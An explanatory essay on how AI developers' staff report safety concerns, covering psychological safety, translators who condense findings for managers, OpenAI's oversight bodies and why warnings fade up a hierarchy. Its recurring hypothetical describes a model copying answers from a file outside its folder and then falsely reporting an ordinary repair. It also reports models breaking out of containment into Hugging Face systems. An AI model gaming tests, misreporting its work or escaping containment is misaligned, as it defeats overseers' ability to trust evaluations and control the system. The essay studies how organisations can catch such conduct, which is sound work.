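# Internal reporting of AI safety concerns and psychological safety in AI development organisations

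## What are internal reporting and psychological safety?

Internal reporting is the process by which people in an organisation raise a problem with those who have authority over it. At an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, the person reporting may be a researcher who finds that a model has cheated on a test, a content moderator who sees customers using a product dangerously, or an engineer who finds a network connection that nobody can explain. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit errors or object without being punished or humiliated. The two are connected because a report usually starts with someone telling colleagues something awkward.

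The larger AI developers have created oversight bodies, internal groups that judge safety or ethics, and some of these can hold back a product. Their members seldom run the tests or read the logs themselves, relying instead on reports and summaries that other people write. A committee with full power to stop a release may therefore approve a dangerous one if nobody has told it about the danger. Frontline staff, who see a system's behaviour first-hand, may know a great deal about it but have little authority.

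### The path of a concern

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator who tests models before release is measuring how well a new model repairs faulty software. The scores from four hundred runs look good. Reading some of the transcripts, she finds six runs in which the model failed at the repair, searched outside its assigned folder, found a file of expected answers and copied from it. Each time, the model's closing summary described an ordinary repair. Five things have to happen for her finding to affect the release.

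1. Noticing: someone sees the behaviour.
2. Judging: that person decides it is worth raising.
3. Telling: she tells somebody who can act on it.
4. Passing on: those who hear it carry it to the people with authority over the release.
5. Deciding and answering: someone with that authority decides what to do, and the evaluator hears what and why.

Whether people notice a problem depends on where they look. The six runs count as passes, so an evaluator who reads only the score sheet has nothing to report, and with a launch a week away, reading transcripts may be the first task dropped. Automated checks help only where a company runs them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. In such cases, a problem can go unreported even if nobody is afraid or hiding anything,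 because nobody knows about it yet.

An evaluator can misjudge a problem without anyone noticing. Models under test often behave strangely, and most of this behaviour turns out not to matter. The evaluator may attribute the six runs to a badly built test that left the answers where the model could find them, fix the folder and move on. That explanation is tempting because it is partly right, but the model also gave a false account of its work, which fixing the folder doesn't address. However, if staff report every oddity, the people who sort the reports will stop reading them closely.

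Organisational researchers call the next step voice, which means telling someone with the power to act about a problem, doubt or idea at work. Silence is knowingly withholding a concern from those who could act on it, so an evaluator who never saw the six runs, or who honestly took them for a bug, is not silent in this sense. People may stay silent because they fear looking foolish or harming their careers, or because they think speaking up is futile. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) draws a similar distinction. It argues that people will reveal an error if they believe both that colleagues will not reject them for it and that the team can make good use of the information. A concern can also fail to reach anyone who can act on it when the person is neither afraid nor resigned. For example, the evaluator might mention the runs over lunch to a colleague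 with no say in the release and believe she has reported them.

After she tells her manager, other people pass the concern on without her. Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority to decide on it. Along the way, the problem often goes through a translator, an employee with any job title who restates technical findings for managers, lawyers, product teams or boards. A programme manager might write in the launch summary that six of four hundred runs showed irregular file access, with no material effect on the overall score. That sentence is accurate but omits the model's false summaries. Translation can also add information. A colleague on the product side may know that customers will give this model access to their own files, which the evaluator had no way of knowing and which makes her finding more serious. The concern may also wait in a queue because two teams each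 think it belongs to the other.

A real concern can stall at several of these points in turn. OpenAI's technical report describes what happened before the company's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. One team saw odd behaviour in May, on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test did not need to be stopped, and responsible leaders had still not grasped the significance of the models' messages to one another on 5 and 6 July.

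The last step is to decide what to do about the concern and to tell the evaluator, and companies can manage one without the other. Someone with authority may delay the release, order more tests, accept the risk or conclude that there is no significant risk. If nobody decides, the release goes ahead on schedule. The evaluator needs to hear the decision, partly so that she can correct a misunderstanding ("that is not what I saw") and partly because a person who never gets an answer, even a refusal with reasons, may reasonably infer that reporting is pointless. She may think the decision is wrong, and she may be right, but then the company has made a bad judgement on good information, which calls for a different remedy from a warning that never arrived.

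Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger through a protected channel inside the organisation, or to an authority or the public outside it. It covers fewer subjects than voice but can reach people outside the organisation. The evaluator who tells her manager about six strange runs is doing her job, and probably wouldn't think of it as whistleblowing. She might turn to whistleblowing later if the manager told her to delete the transcripts.

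### Psychological safety

Psychological safety most directly affects whether an evaluator tells someone about a concern. It also affects whether the concern is passed on by a manager, who takes much the same risk by carrying bad news upward. It may even help people judge whether something is odd, since they often find out by asking a colleague, which exposes what they do not know. It cannot make anyone read a transcript or make an executive decide well.

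*Antecedents of psychological safety in agile software development teams* (Alami, Zahedi and Krancher, 2023) traces the idea of psychological safety to Schein and Bennis, who were interested in the 1960s in whether people feel secure enough to cope with change, and to Kahn, who revived the subject 25 years later. Edmondson treated it as a property of teams and defined it as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". The risk is of appearing incompetent, or of making a bad impression on those who decide promotions and project assignments. The belief is mostly tacit, and team members take it for granted.

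Her earlier research in hospitals shows why she described the belief as one held by a team. A nurse in one team told her that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse in another team at the same hospital said of mistakes, "You get put on trial!" Psychological safety may likewise vary between teams in an AI company, so executives may not be able to measure or announce a single level for the whole company.

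To measure the belief, Edmondson asked team members to rate seven statements on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". In paraphrase they run:

1. Teammates often hold a mistake against the person who made it.
2. Members can raise problems and difficult issues.
3. People on the team sometimes reject others for being different.
4. Taking a risk on this team is safe.
5. Asking other members for help is difficult.
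6. Nobody on the team would deliberately undermine my efforts.
7. My particular skills and talents find recognition and use here.

Agreeing with the statements about mistakes being held against people, rejection and difficulty in asking for help lowers the team's score. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a summary of the study, reports that 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer returned the survey, that several statements came from earlier interviews there, and that the scale had an alpha of 0.82. Alpha measures how far the answers to a set of questions vary together. For *k* questions whose answers have an average correlation of *r*, its standardised form is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The 21 correlations that Edmondson printed average about 0.40, which gives 0.82 for seven questions. That is respectable by the usual conventions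 and means that the seven answers are consistent with one another, but it does not show exactly what they measure.

All seven statements concern the respondent's own team, which limits the scale's use for studying reporting. The evaluator could give her team top marks and still dread explaining a late launch to a vice-president. Only one statement explicitly mentions raising problems, although its correlation with the statement that taking risks is safe was 0.56, the highest for any pair. The wording also varies between studies. For software developers, Alami and colleagues replaced rejection "for being different" with rejection over the ideas a person proposes, and gave examples of risks, including raising difficult issues and disclosing gaps in one's knowledge. Anyone comparing scores from two companies should first check that the staff answered the same questions.

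Psychological safety is easily confused with comfort. Edmondson warned against equating it with constant good feeling or closeness, because research on groupthink had found that members of close-knit groups can become less willing to disagree. Her description of a climate in which people are "comfortable being themselves" blurs the distinction a little. A team in which everyone gets on and nobody contradicts the lead researcher may have low psychological safety.

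Psychological safety also differs from trust in one person. Edmondson used a definition of trust as the expectation that others' future actions will favour one's interests, strong enough that one is willing to be vulnerable to those actions. The evaluator might trust her manager completely and still say nothing in the weekly meeting, because she has seen how the others treat people who hold things up. If that manager leaves, she also loses her route for raising concerns. However, Edmondson acknowledged that her data could not conclusively separate psychological safety from trust and similar concepts, so the distinction is clearer in theory than in survey data.

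Psychological safety is also different from low standards. Edmondson excluded "a careless sense of permissiveness" from the concept, and the first nurse was ready to report errors because errors with those drugs were so serious. Edmondson found that psychologically safer teams did more of the things that allow learning, such as discussing errors, but a survey taken at one moment could not show which caused which.

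Legal protection is different from psychological safety, which is a belief about how colleagues will react. A law may forbid retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, exclusion or loss of pay as punishment for raising a concern, and may offer a remedy afterwards. An employee with every statutory protection can still expect ridicule for speaking up. People in a friendly team can speak freely for years without any legal protection, but this can end when the team changes.

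### Who sits where in an AI company

Frontier companies, those building the most capable models, are organised differently but have certain jobs in common. Research teams train the models and evaluation teams test them, so both are well placed to see odd behaviour first. On-call responders take turns answering alarms and may have to decide within minutes whether one matters. Programme managers keep the launch schedule and chase the approvals it needs. Legal and policy staff work out what the company must tell regulators and what it has promised the public. These last groups often end up explaining issues to executives, who read the documents they write. A safety advisory group of senior staff may sit above these teams, with a committee of the board above it.

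OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on risks of severe harm, describes the two upper bodies in some detail. A Safety Advisory Group made up of leaders from across the company reviews test results and safeguards before any release the policy covers. It can recommend going ahead, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose others. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the group, which under the policy cannot "filibuster". One argument for this design is that one identifiable person answers for the decision and no committee can block a release by delaying its review. A drawback is that the person who receives the group's warnings also appoints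 its members.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has firmer powers. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee, whose formation it announced in May 2024, can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The *Preparedness Framework* adds that the committee can review decisions and require reports from Leadership, and that the board can reverse a decision. How the committee gets its information is less clear. OpenAI's original 2023 plan, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, had the advisory group send its reports to leadership and the board at the same time. In the 2025 version, the group's recommendations go to Leadership, and the committee has "visibility into processes".

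The policy most closely tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Its threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that copies answers and conceals it, as in the evaluator's six runs, fits none of these categories. The nearest match is perhaps a secondary research category for models that undermine their safeguards, including by deception. Findings in such categories reach the advisory group through periodic reviews. Her concern might therefore reach the group quickly, as part of a case about a model that is already dangerous in some other way, or months later in a digest, depending on how someone lower in the organisation classifies it.

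She, like any employee, can also use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a suspected breach of the framework. Employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists "employee escalation" as one way of detecting a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, user feedback and notice from regulators or the press. Staff then assess whether the event qualifies, decide how severe it is and notify the appropriate teams. The published procedure covers investigation, repair and outside reporting, but doesn't include replying to the employee who raised the matter.

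OpenAI has shortened the reporting path for some alarms. Since August 2026, when its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes straight to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which puts the burden of proof on continuing the activity. The rule applies only to alerts from the monitoring system, so an evaluator's unease about six transcripts does not trigger the 30-minute limit.

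The middle of the reporting structure has also changed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI said that its research leaders in these fields report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. As TNW noted, a central team can become a place where people file warnings and leave them, and specialists who sit beside the engineers may understand a warning sooner. But when the work is divided, no single team sees all of it. This seems to me most likely to harm concerns like the evaluator's, which belong to no single speciality.

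The committee at the top had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to court testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, cited in Not For Private Gain (2026), a report critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Kolter also testified that the committee's requests for more data had delayed other models and that it had met no pushback. The report notes that the committee, which now belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, consists of part-time members, and it found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. It also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he hoped to supply expertise, and that outsiders should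 judge OpenAI and other developers by behaviour and results they can verify for themselves.

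## How do people who translate technical matters change what managers hear?

The part-time members of OpenAI's board committee, like most senior managers at AI companies, depend on documents that other people write. A vice-president with an hour to review a launch can't read four hundred transcripts, and might not know what to look for in them. Translators read them and restate the findings for her. An evaluation lead translates when she writes the weekly report, as does a lawyer who tells a product team what a test result means for a contract.

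Besides simplifying the language, translators choose which results managers hear about, because a testing programme produces hundreds and a launch meeting has time for perhaps five. They turn measurements into categories. A behaviour seen in 5% of runs becomes a "known issue" or an "anomaly", and the category often determines which team deals with it. They attach a severity, usually on a scale of three or four levels, and propose a decision, if only by writing "no action needed". They also vouch for the finding. A manager who can't check a result herself will ask whether the person bringing it is usually right, so the same six transcripts may delay a launch when a trusted lead presents them but have no effect when a new contractor does.

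### From a test result to a status line

Suppose the evaluator who found six runs with copied answers had time to read only a random 120 of the 400 transcripts. Six in 120 is 5%, but with so small a sample the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11% (a 95% confidence interval). She was testing last week's version of the model, with access to fewer files than customers will give it. A colleague thinks a badly built test explains everything. The evaluator disagrees, because the model also misreported what it had done. Her note is then restated three times.

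| Document | Wording | What the writer dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's note | "In 6 of 120 transcripts (true rate perhaps 2–11%) the model copied answers from outside its folder, then reported an ordinary repair. This was last week's version, with less file access than customers will allow. A colleague blames the test set-up. I don't think that explains the false reports, and would like two days to read the other 280." | |
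| Team lead's weekly report | "On last week's version, six runs accessed files outside the task folder, probably because of a set-up error. We have fixed it." | The range, the sample size, the false reports, the evaluator's disagreement and her request for time |
| Programme manager's risk register | "Irregular file access in 6 of 400 runs. No material effect on score. Severity: low. Closed." | The test conditions and the word "probably" |
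| Launch status | "Coding evaluations: green." | Any sign that something happened |

Nobody in this example lied. The team lead wanted a short report, and the programme manager had to enter a severity because the register has a box for one. Her "6 of 400" was an easy mistake to make because the lead had left out how many transcripts the evaluator read. She used the only total she knew, which turned a rate of 5% into 1.5%. The disagreement was lost less visibly when the lead adopted the colleague's explanation as the probable cause, since later readers had no way of knowing that the person who found the problem rejected it.

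Lack of space only partly explains the omission, since "Green, except that 6 of 120 transcripts show copied answers and false reports; evaluator wants two more days" would fit in most status boxes. It would also require someone to decide about the two days, which a plain "green" does not. Long hierarchies lose information for other reasons too, but here it was lost among just three people, all of them careful.

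Organisational researchers call this work knowledge brokerage. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) explains that a broker must first take a finding out of its original setting and state it in general terms, then fit it to the setting of the people who will use it. The programme manager did only the first. She removed the test conditions without asking how the product's conditions would differ, which was what the vice-president most needed to know.

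Waardenburg also draws on the management scholar Carlile's distinction between kinds of boundary that knowledge has to cross. Two groups may only need to pass data to each other, which takes little effort. They may use the same words differently, as when "pass" means a correct answer to a launch manager and an honestly produced one to an evaluator. A broker can explain the difference. But if their interests conflict, brokerage is not enough. With a launch a week away, the evaluator and the launch manager might understand each other perfectly and still want different things. However the six runs were described, somebody with authority over both people would have to decide.

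### Studies of people who translate

Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, interviewed 14 people who held jobs in AI ethics or responsible AI between June 2021 and February 2022. The interviewees often called themselves translators and facilitators. Much of their difficulty came from words that several professions use in different senses. "Fairness" means one thing to a statistician and another to a lawyer, and an interviewee might have to explain each one's meaning to the other before the two could discuss a product.

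Rismani and Moon also analysed 79 job advertisements from 2020 to 2022. Employers looking for researchers in law, philosophy and social science wanted someone to act as a liaison and translator between research, product, policy and legal teams. They also asked technical researchers for good communication skills, but only a few of the eight advertisements for engineers, who would build the tools for testing models, mentioned such skills. An engineer hired without being asked for these skills may well rely on someone else to explain what the tests found. The interviews are limited because people were describing their own jobs, and Rismani and Moon did not compare what their interviewees passed on with what they had received.

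Waardenburg could come closer to making that comparison because she watched translators at work. Her study of intelligence officers in the Dutch police ran from October 2016 to April 2019 and included 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews. She published a version of it with Huysman and Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. The officers had to explain the output of the Crime Anticipation System to police managers. This program predicted a week ahead where and when burglaries and other common crimes were likely. The data scientists who built it worked in another building and met the officers about twice a year. They assumed that the officers needed no technical understanding because the officers "just get the maps". Police managers, one of whom told an officer "You lost me at http", did not want to use the program themselves.

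At first the officers passed on every prediction because they were afraid of leaving out one that turned out to be right. For each weekly report they made 168 selections from a drop-down menu and typed the predictions into a list. The managers found the lists too long and unspecific to use. The officers then tried to interpret the predictions by asking patrol officers about door locks and street lighting, and by searching police records for suspects whose names and pictures they could add. They also asked the data scientists what each prediction was based on. "Even if it's only a top three, that's already something," one officer said, but a data scientist emailed them a link to the full list of variables.

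The officers began as low-status back-office staff who looked things up on request. They eventually replaced the predictions with their own judgement, basing their recommendations on reports they ran themselves on police data. "We don't refer to CAS anymore," said one, using the program's initials. She said managers at the meetings always followed the officers' recommendations.

Waardenburg attributes this change to the opacity of machine learning, which left the officers unable to understand what they were supposed to translate. That is probably only part of the reason. The program used logistic regression, a fairly simple method that estimates the probability *p* of a crime in a given square of the map from 47 variables:

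log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇

The difference between each product *b*ᵢ*x*ᵢ and its average over all squares is the amount by which that variable raised or lowered the score. The developers could therefore have printed the three largest contributions beside each prediction. The officers had asked for this information, although it would not have shown what caused a burglary. If the officers had worked down the corridor from the data scientists, they might have kept using the program.

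It is also unclear whether the officers' own recommendations were worse than the program's. Waardenburg studied how their work changed, not how many burglaries it prevented, and the officers knew about locks and suspects, information the program lacked. A manager who never opened the program could not compare the two sets of recommendations. Translators at AI developers are better placed in some ways, since they can often ask the evaluator in person what she saw. But a busy vice-president depends on her translator much as the police managers did on theirs.

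### Putting a concern in terms that managers use

A translator who only restates a finding accurately may still fail to get anyone to act on it. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies who had worked on AI fairness. One data scientist had written a checklist to help product teams check for racial bias, and the company had turned it down several times. A teammate then suggested adding the questions to a privacy questionnaire that every team already had to complete before a launch. The company took privacy seriously, so nobody needed persuading to fill in the form, and people from other teams began to say they wanted to work on fairness too.

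Others used numbers. One product manager scored features from 1 to 10 and gave low marks to those without any fairness analysis, because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". Another used a software toolkit to calculate how a model's results differed between groups of people. This made it much easier to talk to data scientists, but the practitioner admitted that the figures were often a poor stand-in for actual harm. Some preferred to bring people together, including a product manager who turned regular staff meetings into joint reviews, where engineers and product staff went through the model's errors and agreed what they meant for users. These reviews take more of everyone's time than a score, but the engineers hear about the users directly.

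The data scientist with the questionnaire doubted that relying on the privacy team was sustainable. Everyone who described this tactic worked for a company with at least 25,000 employees, and a smaller developer may have no such procedure. The sample may also make the tactics look more effective than they are. All the participants had already worked on fairness, and many people who answered the invitation dropped out, so the sample probably leaves out people who had tried and given up.

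*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. It identifies four arguments that practitioners use, or could use, to win managers' support: that responsible AI work need not take much effort, that it pays in the long run or protects the company's reputation, that customers want it, and that the law requires it or soon will. The legal argument works especially well in companies with established compliance departments, whose warnings already get attention and money.

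There is a good case for arguing this way, because managers have duties to customers, owners and the law, and need to know how a finding affects those duties. In the evaluator's case, a lawyer might notice that the sales contract promises customers an accurate record of every change the model makes to their files. The company would then have to deal with the false reports before launch, whatever anyone thinks about the test folder.

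However, some concerns have no business case, or none that anyone can show this quarter. The people harmed may not be customers and may be unable to sue. A finding may matter mainly because a more capable model could do the same thing on a larger scale in two years. The review cites work by Hadley and colleagues on companies that adopt ethical practices only where these suit their commercial incentives, and other studies of companies that adopted fairness tools largely for public relations. A translator who knows that only commercial arguments succeed may stop raising other concerns, and managers will not know they have missed any.

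The choice of argument can also change the remedy. If translators present the evaluator's finding as a breach of contract, the company can resolve the breach by rewriting the contract, and the model will go on misreporting its work. If they present it as a reputational risk, the company may respond by preparing a press statement. Translators can guard against this by stating the original problem next to the commercial one, although this lengthens the status line.

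### When everything goes through a few people

Deng and colleagues' 2026 review suggests that companies have improved at this work but are not yet good at it. Since about 2023, studies have found more dedicated jobs, more routine fairness testing and more documents that several professions can use. In one project, researchers worked with developers and compliance specialists to design a form for assessing an AI system's impact. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers reviewed report that even people with responsible AI duties often lack the expertise for them. Technical staff often have no training in explaining test results to managers or compliance officers, while people from law, ethics and design struggle to turn a policy into instructions that an engineer can follow. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues described much the same divide in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020). In their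 account, an engineer may choose one measure of fairness and miss how a court or an employer will use the system, and a social scientist may offer an idea of justice too complex to implement.

Some errors happen before a translator writes anything. The review describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists did not fully understand charts of a model's workings but trusted them anyway, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour. Even an accurate report of their conclusions would have passed the mistake on to a manager.

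There is less evidence about the companies building the most capable models. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, and most concerned older kinds of AI that predict or classify. The reviewers, five of whom work at Microsoft Research, say that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind need study. They also want more research on product managers, lawyers, policy staff and executives, who would write and read the evaluator's launch status. Conclusions about these groups still rest partly on analogy.

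In the 2023 interviews, Deng and colleagues found that translation fell to a small number of motivated people, and that most employers gave them no credit for it in annual reviews. A machine-learning engineer at a small consultancy wrote an introduction to AI fairness in her spare time, and it became standard reading for new employees. A research scientist complained that engineers would walk out of meetings and leave one person to finish the job. When a translator resigns or falls ill, the company loses her labour, her contacts and her sense of which results are odd. Translators can also face personal risks, which gives them another reason to leave.

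Having a translator may also encourage everyone else to stop paying attention. Schiff and colleagues called this the "many hands" problem, in which engineers expect managers or social-responsibility staff to consider a product's wider effects, managers see their duty as producing good products and revenue, and the ethicists may be outside advisers with no real say. An engineer who notices something odd can reasonably assume the safety lead already knows about it.

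A translator in this position becomes a gatekeeper, whether or not she wants to be one. If she misjudges a finding, or has come to share the launch team's view of what counts as serious, the people above her may not find out. But somebody still has to choose what to pass on. The Dutch intelligence officers began by forwarding every prediction, and the managers ignored the lists. It is safer if the evaluator can see what the translator wrote and can contact the vice-president directly.

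### Moving the translators

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since 2024. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) lists three safety teams that the company closed before July 2026. It dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. It closed the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. In July 2026, as the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team at the end of that month, but OpenAI denies this.

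These changes affected translation differently. Closing Superalignment, a research team, mainly reduced the supply of findings, whereas Preparedness staff both produced results and put them into the categories that leaders used. According to TNW, nobody appears to have lost their job when Preparedness work moved to senior staff in existing teams, so the expertise may still be there. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, stayed at OpenAI to study AI systems that improve themselves.

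OpenAI argued that the July merger would give safety staff more influence. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote to employees that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is plausible, because a safety researcher who sits with the people training a model may hear about the six runs before anyone has written a status line, and can ask the evaluator what the model did. Distance from the developers was a large part of what went wrong in the Dutch police.

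Critics cited by TNW replied that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less power to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. This matters even if the team's members are not timid. A translator who spends every day with the model's developers will hear their reasons for thinking a problem minor far more often than the evaluator's reasons for thinking it serious. The executive in charge of both groups can also settle a disagreement between them before anyone above her learns of it, much as the evaluator's team lead did in the weekly report. There is no public evidence that Glaese has done this, but the arrangement has this weakness whoever holds the post. Its advantage is that the same executive can order the developers to fix the problem.

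Frequent reorganisation causes problems under any arrangement. Managers trust a translator partly because of her record, and a new translator has to build one from nothing. Evaluators also need to know whom to tell. According to TNW, the Financial Times found that the repeated reshuffles had frustrated OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI did slow the development of its next model in early August 2026, after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a threshold the company calls critical. It has not said who made that decision. The episode is evidence that someone could still stop a model after the reorganisation, but the concern was easy to translate for managers because the company's policy already contained the category and the severity. Nobody had to invent or argue for them. The evaluator's six transcripts come with neither, so what a vice-president hears about them depends far more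 on who writes them up and whom that person works for.

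## Why do warnings weaken as they move up a hierarchy?

The evaluator's finding about copied answers lost most of its content while passing between three careful people. In a large company a warning may have to pass through more people than that, and the losses multiply. Suppose that *n* people in turn have to pass on a serious warning, and that each does so with probability *a*, whatever the others do. The probability that it arrives is

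*P* = *a*ⁿ

If *a* is 0.8 and *n* is 5, *P* is about 0.33, so about two-thirds of warnings never reach the top even though each of the five people passes on four out of five. For 90% to reach the top, each person would have to pass on about 98%.

Adding a second route through five different people would raise the chance that at least one copy of the warning arrives from 0.33 to 1 − (1 − 0.33)², or about 0.55. Removing two people from the original chain instead would raise it to 0.51, and increasing everyone's reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.59.

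The chance is 0.55 only if the two routes fail independently, and often they won't. If both routes end with the same two people, the chance falls to 0.49. Routes with no people in common can still fail for the same reason. Suppose half of all serious warnings look obviously serious, and each person passes these on with probability 0.95, while the other half look ambiguous and are passed on with probability 0.65. The average is still 0.8. Adding a second route then raises the share of obvious warnings that arrive from 77% to 95%, but the share of ambiguous ones only from 12% to 22%. The evaluator's six transcripts were ambiguous, since they came with a plausible innocent explanation. If both routes start from the team lead's weekly report, both also carry the lead's explanation.

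The value of 0.8 is invented. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) observed in *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* that researchers knew little about how hierarchies affect managers' willingness to pass information upward. The calculation shows how quickly small losses add up, but not how many warnings a particular company loses.

### Losses that nobody intends

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson used the same arithmetic to explain why firms cannot grow indefinitely. He defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. A firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 links, so the control that remains from top to bottom is *a*ⁿ⁻¹. Although *a* measures how well instructions travel down, his explanation also covers information travelling up.

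Part of that explanation came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments on serial reproduction, in which each person retold or redrew the previous person's version. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's account of them. After 18 people had copied a drawing of an owl in turn, it had become a recognisable cat. People who retold passages of text changed names and numbers and even reversed conclusions, while believing that they had left out only inessential details. The programme manager who turned 6 of 120 runs into 6 of 400 could also have believed that nothing essential had been lost.

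Williamson also argued that executives' attention is limited. A fully occupied executive who takes charge of another division can learn about it only by giving up some detail about the divisions she already runs. He argued that these losses would occur even if everybody in the firm wanted the same thing, and would be worse if they did not. Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, reached a similar conclusion about public agencies, and his "Law of Diminishing Control" holds that the larger an organisation becomes, the weaker the control of those at the top. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites his point that when many officials each condense a message a little, the final version differs greatly from the original, and this can happen even if every cut is reasonable.

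Removing levels also leaves managers with less time for each subordinate. A firm with a hundred workers needs three levels if each manager has ten subordinates, and four if each has five. The taller firm adds a link, but its managers have twice as much time for each person and may understand them better. If each link preserves 80% of a message (*a* = 0.8), the flatter firm's two links preserve 64%. The taller firm does better only if the extra time raises *a* above about 0.86. At an AI developer, a research manager who reports directly to the chief executive may still misunderstand the evaluator's warning if she has 25 direct reports.

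The economists Marris and Mueller disputed that losses multiply from one level to the next, arguing that effective monitoring could correct errors along the way. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy cannot be more faithful than the original. Their objection is a good one when each person knows only the previous version. However, a vice-president who telephones the evaluator hears the original account, and one call can recover everything that three summaries left out.

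### Red, amber and green

Conflicting interests also distort reports. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing to send them and the receiver cannot check them. The paper shows that when their interests conflict, the sender will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

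Suppose a problem's severity can be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The vice-president wants her response, in delay and extra testing, to match the severity exactly. The team lead knows the severity but would like a response 5 points milder, because the team bears the burden of a delay. If the vice-president believed every number, the lead would report a 60 as a 55. She would learn to add 5, the lead would then subtract more, and soon the numbers would mean nothing. Broad categories can remain credible because they make small understatements impossible. The lead has to choose between two responses that are far apart, and will understate the problem only if the milder one is closer to what the lead wants.

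Lecture slides from Columbia University show how to find the boundaries between categories. The lead must be indifferent between the two responses at each boundary. If the loss from a wrong response grows with the square of the error, each category must be narrower than the one below it by four times the difference in preferences, or 20 points in this example. Three categories then fill the scale as follows.

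| Report | Severity it covers | Vice-president's response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 53 | 27 |
| Amber | 53 to 87 | 70 |
| Red | 87 to 100 | 93 |

At a severity of 53, the lead would like a response of 48, which is halfway between the responses to green and amber. Green covers more than half the scale. The lead is not deceiving anyone, since a vice-president who understands the lead's incentives knows how much green includes, but she still cannot tell from a green report whether the severity is 5 or 50.

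With these preferences, a fourth colour would not be credible. If the lead wanted a response 10 points milder than the vice-president did, amber would disappear and green would run from 0 to 70. At a difference of 25 points or more, every report would be green and the vice-president would learn nothing. In an everyday example from a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, an employer asks job applicants how good they are, and they all say they are good. In this model, an organisation can make reports more informative by bringing the lead's interests closer to the vice-president's, for instance by not tying the lead's bonus to the launch date, but not by adding colours to the form.

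*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof and supplies a correct one, so the theorem stands. Whether the model fits a particular company is less certain. Status colours also save time, which is a good enough reason to use them when everyone's interests agree. The model leaves out reputation, which matters to a lead who will work with the same vice-president for years. It also does not apply to anything the receiver can check. "Probably a set-up error" is cheap talk, but the six transcripts are evidence, and an evaluator who attaches them does not have to rely on the vice-president's trust.

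### Reluctance to bring bad news

People also hold back bad news when they have nothing to gain from doing so. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out other explanations, including the recipient's earlier behaviour towards the messenger, the roles of the two people and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message.

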